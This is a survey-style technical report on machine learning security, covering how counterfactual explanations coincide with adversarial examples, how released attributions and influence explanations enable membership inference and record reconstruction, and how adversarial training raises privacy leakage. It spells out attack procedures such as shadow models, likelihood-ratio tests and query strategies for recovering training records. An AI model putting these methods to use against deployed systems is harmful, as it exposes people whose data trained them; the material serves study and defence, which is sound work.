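# How explainability, privacy and adversarial robustness interact in machine learning security

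## What explanations, privacy attacks and adversarial examples have in common

A machine learning classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, and it is trained on examples whose correct classes are known. Banks use classifiers to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and security firms use them to flag malicious files. Besides accuracy, the people who build, buy or regulate these systems usually want reasons for individual decisions (explainability), confidentiality for the records in the training data (privacy), and correct answers even when someone deliberately alters an input (adversarial robustness).

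Explainability, privacy and adversarial robustness each have their own literature, attacks and defences, but a defence built for one often changes the risk to another. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of these side effects, calls them unintended interactions. Its first example is adversarial training, a standard defence for robustness that also makes it easier to find out whose records a model was trained on. Much of the reason is that explanations, adversarial examples and many privacy attacks use the same geometric information: how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, and how far the input lies from the decision boundary.

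### A classifier, its loss and its boundary

Most classifiers compute a score first and a class second. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write this as $h(x) = g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the scoring function and $g$ turns the score into a label. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lender describes each applicant by two rescaled numbers, current debt $x_1$ and late payments over the past year $x_2$, and computes the risk score

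$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5.$$

The lender refuses applicants with a positive score and lends to those with a negative one. An applicant at (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan. Many models pass the score through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, which turns it into a probability. A score of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 that the applicant is a bad risk, and a score of zero becomes 0.5.

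The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the model's output is from the true label $y$. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters (here the numbers 3, 4 and −5) until the average loss over the training data is low. A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

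One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient matters more here. For the lender's score, it is (3, 4) at every point because the score is linear.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to the other, here the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. A point's distance from that line is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the gradient. The gradient (3, 4) has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the applicant at (2, 1), whose score is 5, is 5/5 = 1 away from the boundary. Moving a distance of 1 directly against the gradient subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and gives the nearest point on the line, (1.4, 0.2). The score there is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

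### What an explanation contains

In this report, an explanation is information about why a model gave a particular output, beyond the output itself. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, points out that explanations can be quite different mathematical objects. Some methods release derivatives, some release a local approximation of the model, and others release an actual input from the other side of the model's decision boundary. These differences matter a great deal for security.

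The largest family is attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the prediction. The simplest attribution is the input gradient. For the refused applicant it is (3, 4), meaning that one more unit of debt raises the risk score by 3 and one more unit of late payments raises it by 4. On images, the same calculation gives a value for each pixel, and the resulting picture is called a saliency map. Integrated Gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one and multiplying it by the change in each feature. With (0, 0) as the reference, the applicant's attributions are 6 for debt and 4 for late payments, which add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference input's score.

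LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to gradients. It generates many variations of the input, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A plain fit of this kind to the lender's score recovers 3 and 4, and also the constant −5. For a neural network, the fit gives an approximation that holds only near the input and depends on how widely LIME spreads its variations.

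SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. It credits each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the average applicant is at (1, 0.5), where the score is zero, then debt gets 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and late payments get 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, which sum to the applicant's score of 5. SHAP therefore ranks debt above late payments, while the gradient ranks them the other way round. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while SHAP values also reflect how far the applicant's features are from average. SHAP values therefore depend on the applicant's own data, unlike the gradient of a linear model, which is constant.

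A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input that receives a different decision, rather than a set of scores. For example, it might show that a lender would have approved an applicant with a little less debt and fewer late payments. Researchers also call this recourse because it shows the applicant how to get a different decision. Influence-based explanations identify the training records that contributed most to a prediction, so publishing them can expose personal information when those records describe people.

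### Adversarial examples and the training that resists them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, and using one against a deployed model is evasion. In the formal version the attacker has a budget $\epsilon$ and looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than the budget, that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y).$$

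The bars stand for a measure of size, which may be Euclidean length or, as is common in work on images, the largest change to any single feature.

Other attacks drop the budget and look for the shortest change that flips the decision. One of them, DeepFool, repeats a single step, which Pawelczyk and colleagues write as

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

For the refused applicant this is −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). One step lands on (1.4, 0.2), the nearest boundary point found above, and an attacker who goes 2% further reaches (1.388, 0.184), where the score is −0.1 and the lender grants the loan. No shorter change reaches the boundary, because a change $\delta$ alters the score by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$, which is at most five times the length of $\delta$ in magnitude. Removing 5 points therefore takes a length of at least 1, and a length of exactly 1 is enough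 only if $\delta$ points in the opposite direction to (3, 4).

Adversarial training is the usual defence. Where ordinary training minimises the loss on the data as they are, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each record within the budget, so that one optimisation sits inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i).$$

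Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $n$ for the number of training records. The inner problem is easy for the lender's model, since the worst change of length $\epsilon$ lowers the applicant's score from 5 to $5 - 5\epsilon$. The logistic loss for a true bad risk is $\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$. The unaltered record has a loss of 0.007, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to gain from it. With a budget of 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.08. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move the record across the decision boundary and the loss rises to 1.31, so training now shifts the parameters to widen the gap between this record and the boundary. In a neural network, the inner maximum has no such formula, and the trainer approximates it with several gradient steps for every batch of data. This makes the model robust against the attacks that the trainer could find. Certified methods, which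 Duddu and colleagues distinguish from such empirical ones, instead prove an upper limit on the loss for every change within the budget.

### The same point under two names

The refused applicant might ask for the closest counterfactual. Measured by Euclidean length, it is a step just past (1.4, 0.2) because, as before, no shorter change reaches the other side. Strictly, no point past the line is the closest, since there is always another one nearer to the limit, (1.4, 0.2). The same change is both the explanation that the lender owes the customer and the smallest attack on the lender's model.

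Pawelczyk and colleagues prove versions of this for methods in actual use. A standard recipe for counterfactuals, due to Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, chooses the new input $x'$ that minimises

$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $s$ is the score one wants to reach, $d$ measures the distance from the original and $\lambda$ sets the price of distance. For a linear score with weights $w$ and squared Euclidean distance, the solution moves the input by $(s - f(x))\,w / (\lambda + \|w\|^2)$. With $s = 0$ this is DeepFool's step, except for the $\lambda$ in the denominator. The penalty makes the method stop short: at $\lambda = 5$ the applicant gets (1.5, 0.33), which still scores 0.83 and still earns a refusal. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the counterfactual slides along the same line to (1.4, 0.2). The paper names a positive value of $\lambda$ at which the two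 methods supposedly coincide, but that seems to be a slip. For this example the value is 25/24, and the paper's own solution then ends at (1.42, 0.23) with a score of 0.2. The match is exact in the limit, or if one simply demands that the counterfactual reach the boundary, and the argument loses nothing by the correction.

The identity requires more than linearity. The counterfactual method and the attack must also measure distance in the same way and be free to change every feature. A method that minimises the sum of absolute changes, so as to change few features, leaves debt alone and proposes (2, −0.25), a negative number of late payments. Late payments in the past year have already happened, so a useful counterfactual for this applicant would change only the debt, from 2 to 0.33, a distance of 1.67 where the attacker needs 1. Designers of counterfactual methods routinely add such restrictions,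 for example to hold age or race fixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues treated every feature as changeable in their experiments to make the comparison with attacks fair, so their figures describe the case most favourable to similarity.

The identity no longer holds exactly for neural networks, because their gradient varies from place to place. A step computed from the gradient at the starting point lands where the boundary would be if the gradient were constant. For example, the curved score $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ has a circle of radius 1 as its boundary, and the point (2, 0) is at distance 1 from it. The score at that point is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the formula gives a step of only 0.75. A second step, from the new point, adds 0.225, and further steps converge on the circle. A deep network has a far more irregular boundary in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. There may be several crossings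 nearby, and two algorithms with different penalties, starting points and stopping rules can find different ones.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how much counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in practice. They trained neural networks on two tabular datasets, Adult (48,842 people, with income above or below 50,000 dollars as the target) and COMPAS (10,000 defendants, with release on bail as the target). For each test record, they computed a counterfactual and an adversarial example and compared which features each had changed most, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wachter's method agreed with DeepFool at 0.97 on COMPAS and 0.93 on Adult, and with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack at 0.93 and 0.92. A second pair, one explanation method and one attack that both search only among records a generative model considers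 realistic, agreed at 1.00 and 0.98. When a gradient method was compared with a realism-constrained one, agreement fell to between 0.63 and 0.74. The outputs therefore differed more by search strategy than by whether the method was meant to explain or to attack.

Curvature does not fully explain the remaining gap, because the same comparison on Adult gave 0.95 and 0.92 rather than 1 for logistic regression, whose score is linear. Optimiser settings and limits on the allowed range of the data presumably explain that shortfall. A rank correlation compares only the order of the changes, so two methods can agree perfectly on it and still stop at different points.

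Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the procedures for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and locate the difference in meaning. A counterfactual explains a decision when its changes correspond to something a person can understand, which changes to raw pixels often do not. Timo Freiesleben, whose work Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss, treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactuals. In the loan example, an applicant who pays down the debt and settles the late bills has become a better risk, so the new decision is correct. If an applicant only types 1.388 and 0.184 into the form, the new decision is wrong, and only this case is an adversarial example. The model receives identical inputs in both cases, so the numbers alone cannot distinguish the two applicants, and a lender that publishes the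 counterfactual gives both the same information.

### Privacy attacks and how to score them

The best-studied privacy attack is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns their diagnosis. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attack works to the extent that the model behaves differently on members and non-members.

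*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard method of membership inference to Reza Shokri and colleagues, who introduced shadow models. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains shadow models on part of it. Because the attacker knows which records were used to train these models (the members), they can record how outputs on members differ from outputs on non-members. They then train a second classifier to recognise the difference and apply it to the target. Later attacks replaced the second classifier with statistical tests, and some use an input's distance from the decision boundary, instead of scores, as the sign of membership.

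Such attacks exploit two properties of a model, overfitting and memorization. Overfitting is the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. A model with 100% accuracy on its training set and 80% on a test set has overfitted by 20 percentage points. Memorization concerns a single record. Duddu and colleagues measure it as the probability that the model labels the record correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after retraining without it. For example, if a model correctly classifies a patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms 95% of the time when trained on the patient's record and 10% of the time when trained without it, the memorization of that record is 0.85. A model with a small average gap can still memorize its outliers, and generative models with little overfitting still reproduce some training records word for word.

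The crudest membership attack, which labels every correctly classified record a member, shows why the choice of metric matters. Against the overfitted model above, it flags all the members but also 80% of the non-members, so it is right 60% of the time in a pool with equal numbers of both. An attack that flags only 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members has an overall accuracy of 51% in the same pool, barely better than a coin toss. Yet among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it flags 210 records, 200 of which were in the training data, and for the people behind those 200 it is far more dangerous than the first attack. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members that an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members. Hamdache and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with the argument that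 average figures hide this kind of leakage.

Reconstruction, or model inversion, recovers all or part of a private record. In the lender's case, suppose someone knows the weights 3 and 4 and the average applicant (1, 0.5), and obtains another customer's SHAP report with the values 3 and 2. Dividing each value by its weight and adding the average gives 1 + 3/3 = 2 and 0.5 + 2/4 = 1, the customer's exact debt and late payments. Real models are rarely this easy to invert, and attackers often recover only one hidden attribute or an approximate image. A related attack, model extraction, builds a copy of the model from its outputs. This harms the model's owner, but attackers can also use the copy to attack people's privacy. The main formal defence against membership inference and reconstruction is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's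 outputs.

None of this shows that explanations increase leakage, since a prediction alone also leaks information. Oksuz and colleagues insist on measuring what they call marginal leakage, the success that an explanation adds to an attack when everything else about the attacker stays fixed, including background knowledge and the number of queries. Many studies change the attack procedure when they add the explanation, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The usual labels for an attacker's access, white-box for seeing the model's parameters and black-box for only sending queries, don't help much either. A service that returns the full input gradient with every answer is black-box in name only. If the lender's model were offered this way, one query would reveal both of its weights.

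### Why a provider cannot drop one property

The law often prevents providers from avoiding these conflicts by giving up one property, even explanations, which are the easiest to give up. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for adverse credit decisions, a duty that Hamdache and colleagues list among the reasons services offer explanations. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, including personal data used for training, and its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European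 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the high-risk requirements as a response to risks including poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, and leaves the GDPR in force. It also postponed those requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed and do not depend on whether technical standards are ready. The right to an explanation is outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it remains unclear whether a refused applicant can invoke the right before December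 2027.

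## Explanation values that reveal who was in the training data

A provider that has to explain its decisions will often release attributions, which are lists of numbers computed from a model trained on private records. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019; final version 2021) started research into whether these numbers reveal those records. In the paper's basic setting, an attacker attempts membership inference on a record after receiving both the model's prediction and its explanation.

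### Why members tend to have small gradients

The lender's model shows the mechanism, provided the explanation concerns the probability and not the raw risk score. The score's gradient is (3, 4) for every applicant and so carries no information about any of them. The sigmoid function makes the gradient of the probability $p$ depend on where the applicant stands:

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(3, 4).$$

The applicant at (2, 1) has a score of 5, a probability of 0.993 and an attribution of (0.020, 0.027). An applicant with a score of 0.5, close to the decision boundary, has a probability of 0.62 and an attribution of (0.71, 0.94), about 35 times as large. The sigmoid is steep near the boundary but almost flat far from it, where small changes in debt or late payments hardly change the probability.

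Shokri and colleagues summarise an attribution $v$ with $n$ entries by its variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - \mu)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries. The variance is 0.00002 for the first applicant and 0.028 for the second. What matters here is really the size of the entries and not their spread, and the sum of their absolute values worked equally well in the experiments.

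Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training records, and in a flexible model this pushes the decision boundary away from them. It does not do this for records outside the training set, so they are more likely to lie where the model's output is still changing. The attacker therefore guesses "member" whenever the variance falls below a threshold $\tau$. This rule fails when the model classifies a non-member confidently but wrongly, because the output is nearly flat there too.

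The lender's model would leak very little this way, since a model with three parameters cannot fit its decision boundary around individual applicants. Shokri and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training small networks on 10,000 synthetic points with between 1 and 10,000 features. Up to about 100 features, gradient size had almost no correlation with membership. A correlation appeared at around 1,000 features, where the points are sparse and the network can fit each of them separately. It weakened once the network could no longer fit even its training data.

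### Setting the threshold

The attacker does not know who the target's members are, so they choose $\tau$ using a shadow model of the same design. They compute explanations for the shadow model's members and non-members, pick the threshold that best separates the two groups, and apply it to the target.

To test this, Shokri and colleagues drew four non-overlapping samples from each dataset, trained a model on half of each sample, and attacked each model in turn, using the others as shadow models. They repeated this 25 times, for 100 attacks per dataset. In every attack, half the candidate records were members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Where there was enough data for three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as one using the best possible threshold, which only someone who already knows the members could compute.

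| Dataset | Records | Features | Accuracy on training / new data | Gradient-variance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 197,324 | 600 | 100% / 75% | succeeds |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 67,330 | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | succeeds |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 60,000 | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | fails |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 60,000 | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | fails |
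| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 101,766 | 127 | 64% / 61% | fails |
| Adult (census records) | 48,842 | 104 | 85% / 85% | fails |

The attack failed for different reasons on different data. The Hospital and Adult models had hardly overfitted, and even an attacker who knew each record's loss did no better than guessing. The image models had overfitted badly and did leak information about membership, but gradient variance differs so much between images that a single threshold cannot separate members from non-members.

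The variance discards most of the explanation, so Shokri and colleagues also trained a neural network to attack the full attribution vector. They gave it a generous advantage by training it on 14,000 of the target model's own explanations, labelled with their true membership, and tested it on another 6,000. It did slightly better than the attack that used only the variance, but still did very poorly on CIFAR-10, Hospital and Adult. Integrated Gradients and other methods that work backwards through the network leaked about as much membership information as the plain gradient, or slightly less.

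In a further experiment, an attack network given the prediction, the explanation and the loss together did no better than one given only the most useful of the three. In the lender's model, for example, the size of the attribution depends only on the probability, so it gives no new information to anyone who already has that probability. On this evidence, the explanation helped an attacker mainly when the service returned only a label with it, and added nothing if the attacker could compute the loss.

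Attacks using LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did no better than guessing. The evidence for LIME was thin. Because it is slow to compute, Shokri and colleagues tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records. At that size the plain gradient attack also failed on Purchase, which leaves Texas as the only informative comparison. They conjectured that methods of this kind are safe because they query the model at artificial points unlike any real data, where its behaviour depends little on particular training records. They also considered this a flaw in the explanations, since an explanation should show when a model has memorized a record. The conjecture has not held up, because Liu and colleagues have since used both LIME and SmoothGrad in a membership attack, as Oksuz and colleagues report.

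### Explanations that return training records

Influence-based explanations leak information much more directly, because they consist of training records. A record's influence on a query is the change in the model's loss on that query after retraining without the record. The service returns the $k$ records with the largest influence. To find out whether someone was in the data, an attacker submits that person's record and checks whether the service returns it. The attack has no false positives, because the service returns only training records.

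Shokri and colleagues tried this on logistic regression with training sets of about 2,000 records. When each explanation contained five records, it included the member's own record for 21% of members in the Adult data, 24% in a set of dog and fish photographs, and 63% in the Hospital data. Unusual records were generally exposed most often. When the service returned only the single most influential record, the attack exposed 16% of all the photographs but 64% of the few that showed birds. It exposed 33% of all Hospital patients but 61% of children under ten, who made up 0.2% of the records. Rarity did not always increase exposure, since the attack exposed hardly anyone under 20 in the Adult data. Almost none of them earned over 50,000 dollars, so the model could classify them by a general rule without relying on individual records.

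The same service also lets an attacker who starts with no records recover exact training records. Random queries soon stop being useful because a few odd or mislabelled records dominate the answers. For logistic regression, though, the queries on which a given record has no influence form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The attacker works out that surface from a handful of queries and chooses the next query from it, so the answer has to be a different record. Each recovered record removes one dimension from the space left to query, which limits how many records the attack can recover. It recovers nearly all of them only when features outnumber records. In the photograph dataset, which has 2,048 features, it recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records. It recovered about 92 of 2,000 records in Adult, which has 104 features, and 81 of 2,000 in Hospital, which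 has 127.

### Comparing each record with itself

The failure on images came from using one threshold for pictures that differ greatly from one another. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, avoided this problem by comparing each image's explanation with explanations of the same image from other models. They trained 33 models, each on a random half of 20,000 images, so every image was in the training data of some models but not others. Each model served once as the target, with the other 32 as shadow models. For a given image, the attacker computes the variance of the explanation from each shadow model, then fits one normal distribution to the variances from models that trained on the image and another to the variances from models that did not. The attacker then computes a likelihood ratio by dividing the probability density of the target's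 variance under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the image. A second version of the attack replaces the variance with the sum of the explanation's absolute values.

The attack targeted vision transformers, a type of image network. The models had been pretrained on a large public collection, and Huang and colleagues then trained them further on the dataset in question. The explanation in the table is the gradient multiplied by the input. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

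| Dataset and attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single threshold on variance | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, likelihood ratio on variance | 2.5% | 12.0% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, likelihood ratio on absolute values | 9.3% | 15.6% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, single threshold on variance | 0.21% | 1.6% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, likelihood ratio on variance | 2.0% | 12.1% | 0.67 |
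| CIFAR-100, likelihood ratio on absolute values | 2.2% | 13.0% | 0.72 |

The stronger attack barely changed the average measure, but it confidently identified at least ten times as many members as the single threshold. The single threshold did little better than guessing, which would find members at the false-positive rate. Image explanations did leak membership after all, even though the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted only a little, scoring 100% on their training data and 96% on new images. On German traffic signs, where the networks classified 99.9% of new images correctly, even the stronger attack found only 0.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

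Huang and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio attack on the loss for one CIFAR-10 model. It found 5.4% of members at the strict rate, compared with 9.3% for the attack on the absolute values of the explanation. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that explanations add nothing once the attacker has the loss, but it does not settle the question, because no attacker in the comparison used both the loss and the explanation.

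They say the attack needs no true labels. This is true of the final score, but the shadow models have to train on the candidate record together with its label. Shokri and colleagues had decided against individual thresholds partly for this reason and partly because earlier work on loss suggested that the gain would be small. An attacker could presumably use the target model's predicted label instead. The computation is harder to avoid, since the method needs dozens of models and an explanation from each of them for every record. In the same study, fine-tuning under differential privacy brought most of these attacks close to random guessing.

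### Fifteen methods and what makes them leak

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets against an attacker who sees only the explanation. The attacker trains one shadow model, then a classifier that learns to recognise the explanations of training-set members. The standard attack was nearly useless on CIFAR-10, finding 0.07% to 0.52% of members across seven methods at a 0.1% false positive rate. Ben Hmida and colleagues then took the shadow model's non-members from a different distribution than its members, repeated the whole procedure with 20 random seeds and kept the best run. The range for the same seven methods rose to 0.95% to 10.4%, with the highest rates for SmoothGrad and LIME.

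They report up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had found. Their main comparison is with the attack by Liu and colleagues, which perturbs the features an explanation ranks highest. The 74.9% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results table. On the traffic signs, the share of members found through Integrated Gradients rises from 1.7% to 43.5%, a far larger increase. On CIFAR-100, the older attack still performs better for five of the seven explanation methods that both groups tested.

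The highest numbers are probably best treated as upper limits. Keeping the best of 20 runs makes sense for a provider who wants to know the worst case, but it overstates what a typical attacker would achieve. The choice of non-members is more worrying. A classifier trained on members from one distribution and non-members from another can learn to tell the distributions apart instead of recognising membership, and if the test records differ in the same way, this will raise its score. For the gradient multiplied by the input, *DeepLeak* reports 46.4% on the traffic signs, against the 0.9% that Huang and colleagues found with 32 shadow models, though the two groups attacked different networks, which may explain part of the gap. The shadow model in the main experiments also trained on some of the target's own members, but this is less serious, because the attack still found 5.7% through SmoothGrad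 and 4.6% through LIME when Ben Hmida and colleagues used separate data on CIFAR-10.

The study is more useful for its account of what makes an explanation leak. Ben Hmida and colleagues point to outlying gradient values, to sparsity, meaning that a few features carry most of the weight, and to sensitivity, which they define as the largest change in the explanation $E$ when the input moves by no more than a small distance $r$:

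$$S = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|.$$

A sensitive explanation captures fine local detail in the function the model has learned, which is where the effects of fitting individual records appear. Coarser settings reduced leakage by smoothing out that detail. SHAP leaked less with fewer image patches, and Integrated Gradients leaked less when it averaged over more steps.

The type of method is a poorer guide to how many members are exposed, as Oksuz and colleagues also conclude from these results. Occlusion and Anchors both alter the input, but their results were at opposite extremes. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the prediction drops, exposed about 1% of members or fewer on every dataset. Anchors, which looks for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction, exposed 45% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the traffic signs. Its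 output is about as sparse as an explanation can be. The methods' ranking doesn't depend on sensitivity alone either. SmoothGrad is designed to steady the gradient, yet on CIFAR-10 it exposed 10.4% of members, compared with 5.2% for a plain saliency map.

### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried to make explanations safer without retraining the model. For the ten methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leak less. For the other five, including saliency maps, they altered the finished attribution in three steps, illustrated here with the invented values (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, 0.02). Clipping limits every value to a fixed range. If the range is −0.5 to 0.5, the outlier 0.9 becomes 0.5. Masking then sets weak values to zero, leaving (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0). Finally, random noise changes the values to something like (0.46, 0.03, 0.34, −0.02).

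They report that these measures cut leakage by 46.5 to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. For saliency maps on CIFAR-100, the share of members identified fell from 18.8% to zero. But large relative cuts can still leave many members exposed. After hardening, Anchors still revealed 20% of the members on CIFAR-100, and Integrated Gradients revealed 16% on the traffic signs.

The utility figure needs careful interpretation because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured utility by sensitivity. An explanation counted as more useful if it changed less when the input changed slightly. They considered measuring how faithfully an explanation describes the model, but dropped that measure because its values varied wildly between methods. Sensitivity rose in 8 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, and the 3.3% works out as the average rise over those 8. It fell in most of the others,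 which the study counts as a gain.

Stability is a poor measure of usefulness here. An explanation that showed the same picture for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, which is a perfect score. The added noise also makes the score look better than it should. On the traffic signs, masking alone raised the sensitivity of saliency maps by 114%, while clipping and masking followed by noise lowered it by 89%. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute such drops to the noise, which hides the small changes the measure is meant to detect. The 3.3% figure also does not show whether a doctor or a loan applicant could still learn anything from the hardened explanation.

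The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence either. The hardening procedure applies a finished attack model to each candidate setting and keeps the settings that defeat it. The attacker never retrains on hardened explanations, although anyone who knew of the defence could clip, mask and blur the shadow model's explanations in the same way and train on those. The unadapted attack is also brittle. When Ben Hmida and colleagues gave the shadow model a different architecture, the success rate for one gradient method, Guided Backpropagation, fell from 10.9% to zero with no defence in place. A success rate of zero after hardening may therefore mean only that the explanations no longer resemble those the attack was trained on. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee and offer it as an empirical complement to differential privacy.

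### Publishing a simple copy of the model

All these attacks and defences concern explanations of single decisions. A provider can also explain a complicated model as a whole by training a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it and publishing this global surrogate. Naretto and colleagues tested membership inference on such surrogates, using tabular data. Oksuz and colleagues report that the surrogate can leak more about membership than the model it explains, and that the leakage increases as the surrogate imitates the original more closely and overfits more.

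This can happen even if the original model is well protected. Suppose the provider fits the tree to the original training records and lets it grow until one branch contains only a single patient with an unusual history. Anyone who reads the tree can then find a rule that describes only her. Once the tree is public, an attacker needs no further access to the service, so query limits don't help. A provider who discovers the problem later cannot recall the copies.

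## How adversarial training and data poisoning increase membership leakage

Training a model to resist adversarial examples can make membership inference easier, even if the provider releases no explanations. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked image classifiers trained with six robustness defences. On each of three datasets, one or more of the defences at least doubled the attacker's advantage over guessing.

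### Why robust models depend more on single records

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify correctly every point within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of a training record, not only the record itself. A flexible network can do this by bending its decision boundary around individual records, so that nearby inputs might be classified differently if a single record were removed. Song and colleagues tested this by retraining CIFAR-10 classifiers six times, leaving out ten images each time, and comparing the model's confidence on the 60 omitted images before and after. The adversarially trained classifier's confidence changed more than the ordinary one's.

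The protection also carries over only partly to new records. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the method of Aleksander Madry and colleagues correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. This 49-percentage-point difference is called the robust generalization gap. The same network's gap on unaltered images was 13 points, and an ordinary network's was 5.

### Attacking with altered inputs

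The simplest attack in the study guesses "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues added two attacks that exploit the robust generalization gap. In one, the attacker computes an adversarial example from the candidate record, using the perturbation budget from the model's training, and applies the threshold to the model's confidence on that example instead. Suppose a model is 98% confident about both a member and a non-member. If its confidence on their adversarial versions falls to 90% for the member and 20% for the non-member, the two are easy to tell apart. To compute these examples, the attacker needs input gradients, which a service that publishes saliency maps may already provide.

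The other attack works on models with certified defences. The attacker runs the defence's worst-case calculation on the candidate record to get the guaranteed minimum confidence, then compares it with the threshold.

Song and colleagues tested three empirical defences. Madry's method finds altered inputs by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the result back inside the budget after each one. The second defence replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on distance, and the third, TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions on altered and unaltered inputs. The three certified defences calculate their bounds differently. Interval bound propagation (IBP), for example, starts with a range of possible values for each pixel and calculates the resulting range at every layer of the network.

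The study reports membership advantage, defined as

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5),$$

so guessing scores 0, an accuracy of 75% scores 0.50 and a perfect attack scores 1. The pool contained members and non-members in equal proportion. The table gives the most successful threshold attack on each model.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images correct, training / test | Altered images correct, training / test | Attack accuracy | Advantage |
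|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, ordinary | 100% / 98.3% | 4.5% / 2.9% | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| Yale Face, PGD | 99.9% / 96.7% | 99.0% / 77.6% | 68.8% | 0.38 |
| Yale Face, IBP | 99.2% / 85.8% | 94.4% / 69.7% | 76.1% | 0.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 100% / 92.2% | 4.4% / 4.1% | 57.1% | 0.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 99.9% / 90.9% | 96.9% / 68.1% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
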